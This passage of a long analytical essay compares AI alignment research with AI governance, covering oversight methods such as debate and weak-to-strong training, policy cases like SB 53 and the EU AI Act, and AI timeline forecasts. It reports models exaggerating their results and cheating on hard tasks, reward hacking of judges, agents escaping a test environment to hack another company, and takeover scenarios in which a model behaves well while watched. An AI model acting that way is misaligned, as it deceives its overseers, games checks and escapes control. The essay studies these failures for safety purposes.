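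In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt reports that when he used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 for long, difficult projects, they often exaggerated what they had achieved, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished. On very hard tasks, they quite commonly cheated without making this clear. A second AI model that reviewed the work often missed the cheating unless its instructions described what to look for, and sometimes even then.

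Opus 4.5 was the first production model to receive the full set of methods in *Teaching Claude Why*, and it scored 0% on the blackmail tests. This is compatible with Greenblatt's findings, because the tests covered dramatic wrongdoing, while Greenblatt was describing ordinary dishonesty about work. That dishonesty probably comes from training that rewards results for looking good when they are hard to check. Kutasov and colleagues had warned that their methods would not fix that kind of fault.

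Greenblatt's evidence is limited because it comes mainly from one person's experience with two models, on tasks much harder than most people give them. Greenblatt does not think the models have coherent hostile goals, and gave a 70% chance that these problems would be greatly reduced within a year and a 45% chance that they would be almost gone. A supporter of the bumpers plan could say this is how the plan should work, since users noticed a fault after release and the company can fix it.

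But Greenblatt expects similar faults to persist in work that is very hard to check, including much of alignment research. That is a serious problem for *Putting up Bumpers*, which relies on early human-level systems to do a large share of the later safety research. A check can catch blackmail because anyone reading the transcript can recognise it. Designing a check that catches persuasive but mistaken research is much harder, especially if the reviewers are also AI models that the write-up can mislead. Greenblatt's argument is stronger on this point, because the plan can correct a problem only after a warning sign appears.

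The plan also needs time. Its essay concedes that aligning a human-level model may be enormously slow and expensive, in which case developers could succeed only if competition and regulation gave them enough time. According to Cotra, both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported by September 2026 that they had slowed some of their reinforcement learning to improve safety. In its assessment of the incidents, Anthropic supported a coordinated, verifiable way of pacing frontier AI development so that safety research could keep up.

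## Would methods that work today hold for superhuman systems?

After the Mythos 5 incidents, Anthropic could investigate, change its training and try again because the damage was small and somebody noticed it. Neither condition is guaranteed with superhuman AI. Whether alignment research can reach level 5 on the success scale depends on whether methods that work on present models also work on much more capable ones, which is called the problem of transfer. Nobody can test this directly until a superhuman system exists, so the evidence consists of arguments and experiments with stand-ins.

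### The case that success will not carry over

MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) gives a full version of the pessimistic argument. MIRI expects RLHF, which relies on human ratings, to break down completely once people cannot follow a proposed solution or foresee its long-term effects. If raters cannot tell whether a superhuman assistant's million lines of code are safe to run, they will reward code that looks safe.

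Good behaviour under observation is also weak evidence that a system is aligned. MIRI compares relying on it to deciding whether to give someone great power by watching them play a board game when they know they are being judged. A system that wanted control would have reason to cooperate until it had a real chance of taking over, and until then its record would look the same as that of an aligned system. Models can already tell many tests from real use, though this does not show that any of them is waiting for an opportunity to take over.

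Developers improve current models by trial and error, but they would get no second attempt if a superhuman system took control. MIRI therefore says that developers must solve many problems "on the first critical try". Methods learned on systems too weak to take over would have to work immediately on a system strong enough to do so.

MIRI also expects failure because training tends to produce stand-ins for the intended goal. For example, natural selection favoured humans who left descendants, and it gave them a taste for sweet and fatty food. That taste was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. MIRI thinks training will likewise give AI systems goals that match what developers want only under familiar conditions. It considers the odds of aligning superintelligence within a decade extraordinarily low and thinks the work could take several generations of researchers.

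The argument about ratings is the strongest because it follows from how RLHF works. The evolutionary argument is a loose analogy because, unlike in natural selection, AI developers can examine the results partway through training and change the training if the results are bad.

### Irving's case for acting before the answers arrive

Geoffrey Irving also wants to stop building more capable AI, but he is much less sure that alignment will fail. He worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, and is now chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution. Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50% in his *TIME* essay *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*. He expects the outcome to be decided in the next two to ten years.

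Irving uses the figure, which he does not claim is precise, to say that several basic disagreements about the future and safety of AI are still open. He expects them to stay open until it is too late to change course, so he wants a pause now. Anyone who wants proof that a method transfers to superhuman AI must wait until a superhuman system exists.

People who share Irving's uncertainty could reasonably put the risk far below 50%. But neither his conclusion nor the point about timing depends on that figure. A 10% chance of everyone dying would also be a strong reason for delay.

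According to Tom Reed's summary of an interview with him, Irving thinks the companies' alignment plans might work, but sees no compelling evidence that they would still work when systems go from human-level to superhuman. He would slow AI development and use the time for a much broader range of alignment research.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

Researchers can still study a smaller version of the problem, in which a weak model supervises a strong one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, did this at OpenAI, in the Superalignment paper that Kahn named. Their procedure had three steps:

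1. Train a small model on a task with correct answers, then have it label new examples. Some of its labels will be wrong.
2. Train a large model on those flawed labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it can do.

They then calculated the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

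Suppose the small model is right 60% of the time, and the large model is right 90% of the time after training on correct answers. If the large model reaches 75% after learning from the small one, it has recovered 15 of the 30 percentage points between them, so the PGR is 50%. A PGR of 0 means the large model does no better than the small one, and 100% means it does as well as it would after training on correct answers.

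Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, some trained with millions of times more computing power than others. Their results depended heavily on the task.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment or ethics | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, and often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers raised the PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap |
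| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, over 40% for small gaps | Using models of intermediate size as teachers in turn |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Extra training on text without labels, though the student remained far from its best |

A student can outperform its teacher because it already knows a lot from pretraining, so the labels only have to show it which of its abilities the task needs. Burns and colleagues also found that larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes, even though training rewarded copying.

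However, the worst result was on predicting preferences, the task closest to RLHF. The experiment may also have been easier than the real problem. The students were trained on a great deal of human writing, which included examples of human-level performance on these tasks, but nobody has written examples of superhuman performance. And a future model will probably be good at predicting what people believe, which would make human errors easier to copy than a small model's errors. ARC described this danger with its "human simulator".

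Later results have been uneven. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested several methods on eight pairings of language and image models. Its own method did best, recovering between 12% and 31% of the gap on average. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a chat task with two small models. Methods they had tuned by hand recovered 23% of the gap, while a method found by AI agents recovered 97%. They then tried another of the agents' methods, which had recovered 78%, on Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's normal training system. The improvement was half a point, which could have been chance.

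Wen and colleagues suspect that they applied the method badly, and they may be right. But they were moving from a small model to a commercial one, and they could check the answers and try again. If an excellent result can disappear under those conditions, a good PGR on today's models is weak evidence that a method would work on superhuman ones.

The teacher's quality also limits the student. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) finds mathematically that the main limits come from the weak teacher and from what the training optimises, so it is worth trying to improve the teacher.

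### Debate

Scalable oversight covers methods by which weaker judges, human or AI, supervise more capable systems. One of the best known is debate, which Irving proposed in 2018 with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. Two equally capable AI systems defend opposite answers in front of a weaker judge. The hope is that the judge can recognise a flaw in a long argument once the other side points it out, even if the judge could never have found it alone.

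Debate somewhat improves people's judgment. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes five experiments with 507 people, on topics most of the public knows little about. In the main experiment, judges chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single AI adviser arguing for one answer gave no such improvement.

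The low starting point was partly deliberate, since about half the judges began with a mistaken belief about the topic. Even so, judges who are wrong more than 40% of the time are poor supervisors, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. A weighted vote of several people did better, at 65.3%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, although that drop could be chance.

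Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such differences. In their experiments, one model answered a programming or logic problem, another criticised the answer, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The critic helped in three of five pairings, mainly by stopping judges from accepting wrong answers. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Neither was true in the other two pairings. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. If the pattern does hold, a superhuman critic would easily be better than a human judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, but the judge might not be able to check its objections.

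Debate can also improve training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model at Google DeepMind to solve mathematics problems, with a smaller model as judge. When the judge saw only the solution, the trained model learned to exploit the judge's errors, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on the correct answers.

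The more useful finding is that accuracy lasted as training continued, because developers who cannot check answers do not know when to stop. But the critic needed a strict word limit, because in early trials without one it learned to win almost every debate by writing more. Kenton and colleagues think critics will probably exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. However, a critic limited to 150 words may not have room to explain a subtle mistake. These results put debate at level 2, in tests where researchers knew the right answers.

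### How oversight changes as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure what happens as the overseen system pulls ahead. They set models against one another in four games, with one side trying to evade oversight and the other trying to prevent it. They rated the players with Elo scores, which come from chess. If the overseer's score is *G* and its opponent's is *H*, the overseer's chance of winning is:

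*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

A player 400 Elo points behind wins about one game in 11. Engels and colleagues fitted lines showing how skill at each game rises with a model's general ability. They used these lines to calculate the chance of successfully overseeing a system 400 points above the first trusted model in general ability, with the best number of intermediate models.

| Game | The overseer's task | Chance of success |
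|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden killer through discussion | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot sabotage hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest success rate only because a judge who guesses is right half the time. In all four games, the chance of success generally fell as the capability gap between the overseer and the model it oversees grew. These figures are forecasts from fitted lines, and nobody ran the chains of oversight they describe. The models were instructed to deceive, and a model trying to deceive its overseers of its own accord might be better or worse at it. The results are useful mainly for showing that a method's success at one gap is weak evidence of its success at a wider one.

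### Ten generations of supervision

Many plans for superhuman AI have each model supervise a slightly more capable successor. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. If each step is 95% reliable, the chance that ten steps all succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and with 14 steps it drops below half. For a 95% chance that all ten succeed, each step would have to be about 99.5% reliable.

This calculation assumes that success or failure at one step does not change the odds at the next, which could make the result too pessimistic. If the only real doubt is whether the basic method is sound, success at the first step is good evidence for the rest. In the extreme case, the method either works at every step or fails at the first, and the chance of completing all ten is 95%.

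The assumption could also make the result too optimistic. A model with a slight hidden fault might train its successor badly, and that successor would be a worse supervisor for the next model. If reliability started at 95% and fell by one percentage point at each step, the chance of all ten steps succeeding would be about 37%. The 95% is an invented figure, and nobody has measured the real one.

### The optimists' reply

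Optimists can accept the multiplication but dispute its inputs. They argue that each step can be small, since developers will not jump from today's models to a superhuman one. A method that worked on the last model will probably work on a slightly more capable one. Buck Shlegeris argued along these lines in an August 2025 LessWrong discussion of *The Problem*. He wrote that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so pessimists have to explain why the particular difference between two situations would make a method fail. If methods for preventing cheating had kept working up to the point where AI could replace human AI researchers, Shlegeris would expect them to work on a model with ten times the effective computing power.

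The formula from Engels and colleagues shows when smaller steps help. If the target is 400 points above the first trusted model, and overseers and evaders of equal general ability are evenly matched, one big step succeeds about 9% of the time. Two steps of 200 points succeed 24% of the time each, or about 6% together. If an overseer instead has a 400-point advantage over an evader of equal ability, one big step succeeds 50% of the time, two steps about 58% and four steps about 52%. Smaller steps are therefore valuable if catching misbehaviour is easier than hiding it, but taking too many lowers the chance of success.

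The ten-step calculation also treats every failure as final, but a developer who finds a fault can fix it before training the next model. If checks caught four out of five failures, the failure rate per step would drop from 5% to 1%, and the chance of completing ten steps would rise from 60% to about 90%. Paul Christiano, whom a commenter quoted in the same discussion, agrees that alignment has to be right on the first critical try, but he thinks developers can learn something from earlier failures.

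Finally, present models understand human intentions better than many people expected. They usually grasp what a user means, whereas an old worry was that an AI system would carry out instructions literally and disastrously. More capable models should understand people better still. This matters for transfer because, as experiments by Burns and colleagues suggest, if a model already has the right concept, its supervisor only needs to bring it out, and even a flawed supervisor can sometimes do that.

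Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to Shlegeris with a story about a city that raises a dragon. However slowly the dragon grows, one day it will be able to defeat the city's army, and its keepers will have learned everything they know about it before that day. Yudkowsky imagined two dozen things changing between the safe period and the dangerous one. The keepers might see early signs of 12 and anticipate another 6, but the last 6 could still be fatal. He doubted that even two-thirds of the solutions developed in the safe period would work in the dangerous one, and said that two-thirds would not be enough.

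Shlegeris conceded part of this. He wrote that the frightening case is one in which AI systems work against their developers, because the faults developers miss are then the ones most likely to matter. But he saw no reason why methods for preventing scheming should suddenly fail exactly when a model becomes able to take over. Much therefore depends on whether models learn to hide their aims long before they can take control. If they do, developers will be able to study only the clumsier deceivers, and would have to rely on those results for the more skilled ones.

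A system can also understand human intentions without sharing them. MIRI points out that a system can answer an ethics test the way its developers want without having human values. Greenblatt's experience is a milder example, since the models that exaggerated their results probably understood that he wanted an honest report.

The optimists would have a stronger case if researchers could predict how training will affect a model in new situations. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) says the field has repeatedly been surprised. One surprise was emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it misbehave in unrelated ways. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a test of this predictive ability, in which a forecaster learns from weaker models and must predict how a stronger one will behave after training on unfamiliar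 data. Consistently good forecasts of this kind would be better evidence for transfer to superhuman systems than another high score on a current model.

The optimists' reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks failure is almost certain, because it shows how today's methods could transfer to superhuman systems. But it depends on slow progress, reliable checks and faults that appear early. AISI's finding that models are becoming harder to monitor casts doubt on the reliability of checks.

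### Policy has not had this test either

No law or treaty has had to work during a race to build superhuman AI, so governance has not reached level 5 either. Some policies also depend on technical methods that still work on superhuman systems. A law that requires companies to test their models is only as good as the tests, and a system that could deceive a company's evaluators could probably deceive a government's.

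A global pause does not have that weakness, because it would apply before anyone had built a superhuman system. It would have to control companies and governments, which is difficult, but they are not smarter than everyone trying to control them. Nobody has tested whether countries would keep to a pause as the rewards for cheating grew. An inspector who found a secret data centre might still have time to raise the alarm, whereas a developer who found that an alignment method had failed on a superhuman system might not. A pause would also have to last until somebody solved the technical problem, or until people decided never to build such systems.

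Some people who choose technical work accept that policy could do more. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman announced that he would move into AI safety immediately after winning a Fields Medal in 2026, and he has since founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Gowers (2026) reports in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that Tsimerman admits an international treaty to slow AI would probably do far more for safety than better mathematical theory, especially in the short term. He still thinks the theory is worth pursuing, because cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1% would save an expected eight million lives. His comparison is about how much a treaty would help if governments agreed to one, not how likely they are to agree.

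## How does AI governance score by the same measure?

The treaty that Tsimerman would like does not exist, and governments have so far taken much more modest steps. As of early December 2026, five cases cover most of them: California's safety legislation, the EU's duties for general-purpose AI models, government testing institutes, a White House accord and a group of bills in the US Congress. These cases provide a comparison for the research record.

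For a policy, level 2 on the success scale means it is adopted, level 3 means it is enforced on frontier developers, and level 4 means it measurably changes what they do.

### California's veto and its successor

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety protocols, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. It would also have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. Eight of the state's members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, so it stayed at level 1.

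A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener, and it took effect in January 2026. Large frontier developers must now:

- publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage
- publish a report on each new frontier model before releasing it
- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger
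- send the same office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally
- give employees a confidential way to raise safety concerns.

Violations can cost up to $1 million each, according to Brookings, a think tank. But the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures, according to an analysis by California Assembly staff. Developers only have to explain whether and how they manage the risks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published safety frameworks before the law existed, so that duty probably changed little for them. The incident reports, summaries about internal use and threat of a penalty are more of a change.

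*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, explains that SB 53 is mainly meant to produce evidence. Lawmakers who act early may lock in bad rules, and those who wait may leave people exposed, so the law makes companies disclose what they know and lets officials check it.

An early test of this went badly. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho reports that the state said the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists reportable incidents, including loss of control that causes injury or major property damage and a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards. The statute limits that last category to deception that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An AI system can therefore break into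 another company's computers without triggering a report. Wiener thinks Newsom should have kept the original bill. In August, Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026) reported that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, wanted it strengthened.

SB 53 barely reaches level 3. It is in force, and officials have applied its definitions to a frontier developer, though they concluded that the developer had no obligation to them. No one has published a measurement of the law's effect on companies' behaviour. Outsiders would find that effect hard to measure because incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, according to CalMatters' copy of the bill. The law firm Fisher Phillips says the state must begin publishing anonymised summaries by 1 January 2027. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws.

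### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act became law in 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, began to apply on 2 August 2025. Under Article 53, developers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models must run tests that include simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

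Delays weaken this, some written into the Act and others that came later. The Act gave the European Commission no power to fine developers under these rules until 2 August 2026, and it gives developers until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The code of practice, which sets out how a developer can show that it complies, was due in May 2025 but appeared in July. In November 2025 the Commission also proposed postponing the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, such as AI in hiring, by up to 16 months, but it did not propose changing the timetable for general-purpose models.

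Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, far more than California can impose. The Commission has had the power to impose them for only four months, and weak enforcement of the EU's Digital Services Act is a reason not to assume the Commission will use it. The duties are at level 2 and could reach level 3 quickly. It is too early for anyone to have measured an effect on developers.

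### Government testing institutes

The UK founded its AI Security Institute, under another name, in November 2023. Its US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Neither can compel a developer to hand over a model before release.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that lets the US government examine the most advanced AI models for national security risks for up to a month before their public release. Participation is voluntary (Newsday, 2026). An earlier draft had invited companies to give 90 days' access. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the industry worried about product delays and about sharing models with allied countries' testers, and that the final order cut the period to 30 days.

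Developers therefore have no new legal duty, but several give government testers access. The UK institute tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. During the institute's exercise, Mythos 5 also put pressure on a real software developer, and Anthropic then published its own assessment of what had gone wrong. Of the five cases, this comes closest to changing an AI developer's conduct. But it is one episode at one company, and nobody has measured whether government testing makes released models safer.

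Testing scores level 2 on a strict reading of the policy scale, because no agency can enforce it. OpenAI's promise of computing power for Superalignment scored level 2 for the same reason, but OpenAI did not keep that promise, whereas the testing takes place. Testing reaches level 3 if it is judged as alignment methods are, by whether frontier developers use it.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

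1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment in training and in use, and makes sure that they do not hack other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An external auditor assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees everyone involved.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. According to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. It is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The commitment on the board committee is looser, as the companies "will aim to" have it meet by the end of January, according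 to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

None of this is law; Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the accord only a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility. The accord does mention that laws may eventually make sense. Two weeks before the signing, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders that voluntary commitments go only as far as companies allow, and asked for mandatory independent audits.

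The accord is at level 2, because the companies have adopted it but nobody can enforce it. It will be clear in January whether they met the first deadlines. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor, but judging what the auditor achieves is much harder and will depend partly on how good the available tests are.

### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were before Congress on 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

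- **The FRONTIER Act**, revised by Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the administration already does, which suggests that the voluntary testing scheme may be less voluntary than it looks on paper.
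- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican in the House, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues interpret this as a power to ban fully automated AI research, which makes the draft the closest thing in Congress to a rule designed for level 5. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately.

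All three are at level 1, and none requires developers to do anything new. Getting to level 2 is hard. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by 17 September, according to Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Unfinished bills will expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Their sponsors will have to reintroduce them, though Democrats will control the next Congress and several texts are already written.

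### The two records side by side

The table places each research programme and each policy at the highest level it has clearly reached.

| Highest level | Research | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MIRI's agent foundations; ARC's strategies for eliciting latent knowledge | SB 1047; the three bills in Congress |
| 2 | OpenAI's Superalignment (one laboratory result); debate; explaining whole models (small pieces only) | EU duties for general-purpose models; the White House Accord |
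| 3 | RLHF (with some evidence at level 4); training on a constitution; interpretability tools for auditing | SB 53; government testing (as a practice, not a rule) |
| 4 | None in full | None |
| 5 | None | None |

The table cannot give success rates, because it covers only prominent cases and omits the many forgotten papers and bills. It also slightly favours research, because the research programmes are mostly older and neither of the two binding rules has been in force for much longer than a year.

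Research has a clear advantage in the laboratory but only a modest lead at level 3, and that lead comes largely from methods that also improve a company's products. In both columns, the most ambitious work is at the bottom. MIRI and ARC wanted methods that would still work for superhuman AI, and the SAFE AI Act would let officials limit how fast developers approach it. The work that has got furthest requires less of companies. SB 53 requires them to explain their safety plans without specifying what the plans must contain, and RLHF helped them build a chatbot that customers liked.

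Technical alignment and AI governance both depend on company cooperation. Superalignment failed when OpenAI withheld computing power, and government testers see a model early only if its developer agrees. Even SB 53 relies on companies to recognise and report their own incidents. The Accord covers six companies and excludes Microsoft, Amazon and every Chinese developer. Any developer can likewise ignore a safety method.

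Level 4 evidence is scarce in both fields, for different reasons. Alignment researchers can measure how a method changes a model in a test, but real use is harder to observe, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. In governance, almost nobody has tried to measure the effects of policies. A study of SB 53 could compare what companies disclosed before and after January 2026 and check whether New York's and Illinois's laws changed anything further, though the results would be crude because there are so few frontier developers. Level 5 is still untested in both fields.

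### What a legislature can undo, and what a paper cannot do

The best argument for research over governance is that governments can withdraw rules. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Trump revoked it in January 2025. According to Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, he also told officials to end the measures Biden had adopted to regulate advanced AI. In June 2026 he issued two directives that signalled more caution. A company planning its safety work over those three years would have faced a duty, then no duty, then an invitation, but it could have used the InstructGPT paper throughout.

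That advantage applies mainly at levels 1 and 2. A published method stays available, but a company can stop using it at any time without announcing it, which is easier than repealing a law. Some published methods also lose their value, as reading a model's written reasoning will when models no longer need to write it down.

Policy can bind developers that do not want to comply, while research cannot make a company adopt a method it finds slow or expensive. OpenAI opposed SB 53 and must now follow it. Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice in 2025, but the AI Act's duties still apply to it if it offers its models in Europe. This power matters most for work like Buck Shlegeris's 40 or so fairly easy safety measures, because he doubts that companies will carry out many of them unprompted.

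## Do short timelines hurt research as much as legislation?

A law that can bind reluctant companies does little good if it takes effect after somebody has built superhuman AI. People who favour technical work often raise this objection to legislation. In an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Zershaaneh Qureshi put it to Sneha Revanur of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI laws. Qureshi said politics moves "notoriously slowly" and asked how laws could succeed if AGI is only a few years away.

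Short timelines, or forecasts that AI of a stated capability will arrive soon, are a fair objection to legislation, but they count against any work that takes longer than the time available. How far they favour research depends on how short they are and on lead time, the time between starting a piece of work and when it affects frontier developers.

### Where the forecasts stand

Many forecasters shortened their timelines in November 2026, and most cited METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) as the reason. A small METR team spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards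 Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the uncertainty range for the first estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 if it includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers.

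Five days later the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecasts earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development, meaning roughly AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. In August the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029.

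Lifland and colleagues tried several methods. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gave a date between July and the end of 2027, and extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated gave late 2027. Staff estimates of how much AI speeds them up gave mid-2028. The group's full model, using only the runs that matched METR's finding, gave February 2027. Most of these methods rely on data from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the full model had given less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that the group now infers.

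Individual forecasts have changed a lot in both directions. Nikola Jurkovic, who co-wrote METR's October review of Anthropic's risk assessment, originally expected AGI around 2027. In February 2026 he moved his median to the end of 2029 in a note added to *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, because his predictions for 2025 had been a bit too bullish. In November he shortened it to about the end of 2027, mainly because of METR's report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, accepts the general direction but gives a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a probability somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people are treating a possibility as the baseline.

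Some forecasts are much longer. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a panel answered questions in April and May 2026 about AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster, a person with an excellent record of predicting world events, said 2047.

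These dates came before METR's report and concern a broader milestone than automating AI research. They also come from groups that have recently underestimated AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters underestimated it most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were only a little too optimistic. That is a good reason to put less weight on 2050, though someone who misjudged 18 months of benchmark scores could still be right that some occupations will take decades to automate.

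### How long each kind of work takes

Researchers have to develop a method and confirm that its results are real and hold on larger models, and then companies have to adopt it. Legislators have to draft and pass a law, which then has to take effect and be followed. How long all this takes varies enormously within each field.

| Work | Start and finish | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Basic method published in 2017; ChatGPT released in 2022 | About 5 years |
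| Debate | Proposed in 2018; still in controlled tests in 2026 | 8 years so far |
| Anthropic's training against blackmail | Fault published in June 2025; first commercial model with the full set of methods in November 2025 | About 5 months |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | AI Act proposed in April 2021; fines possible from August 2026 | Over 5 years |
| SB 53 | Veto of its predecessor in September 2024; in force in January 2026 | About 15 months |
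| White House Accord | Signed in September 2026; first deadlines in December 2026 | 3 months |

Most of RLHF's five years were spent getting a result good enough to use. Adoption was then quick, with ChatGPT appearing in the same year as the InstructGPT paper. Finding out whether a method works can take a long time, even when the answer is disappointing. Google DeepMind's interpretability team needed about a year to learn that sparse autoencoders did worse than a simpler method at detecting harmful requests.

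The EU AI Act took more than three years to pass, and its duties then took effect after one more year and its fines after two. California's law took effect only about three months after it was signed, though Wiener had already done much of the work for it on SB 1047.

The fast cases depended only on willing parties. Anthropic was fixing its own model and needed nobody's permission, and the accord covered steps that six companies had agreed to take. These cases are also among the less ambitious items in the table. The table leaves out work that was never finished, such as the many bills that die in committee and the project that MIRI gave up after about three years.

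### A worked example

Suppose superhuman AI has an even chance of arriving within two years, and that, as long as it has not arrived, the chance that it arrives in the next year stays the same. The probability that it is still absent then halves every two years. The chance that it comes later than *t* years from now is therefore:

*P* = 2^(−*t*/2)

The two-year median is an assumption. It is later than the shortest November forecasts and far earlier than the panel's. Three pieces of work, also with assumed lead times, might start today:

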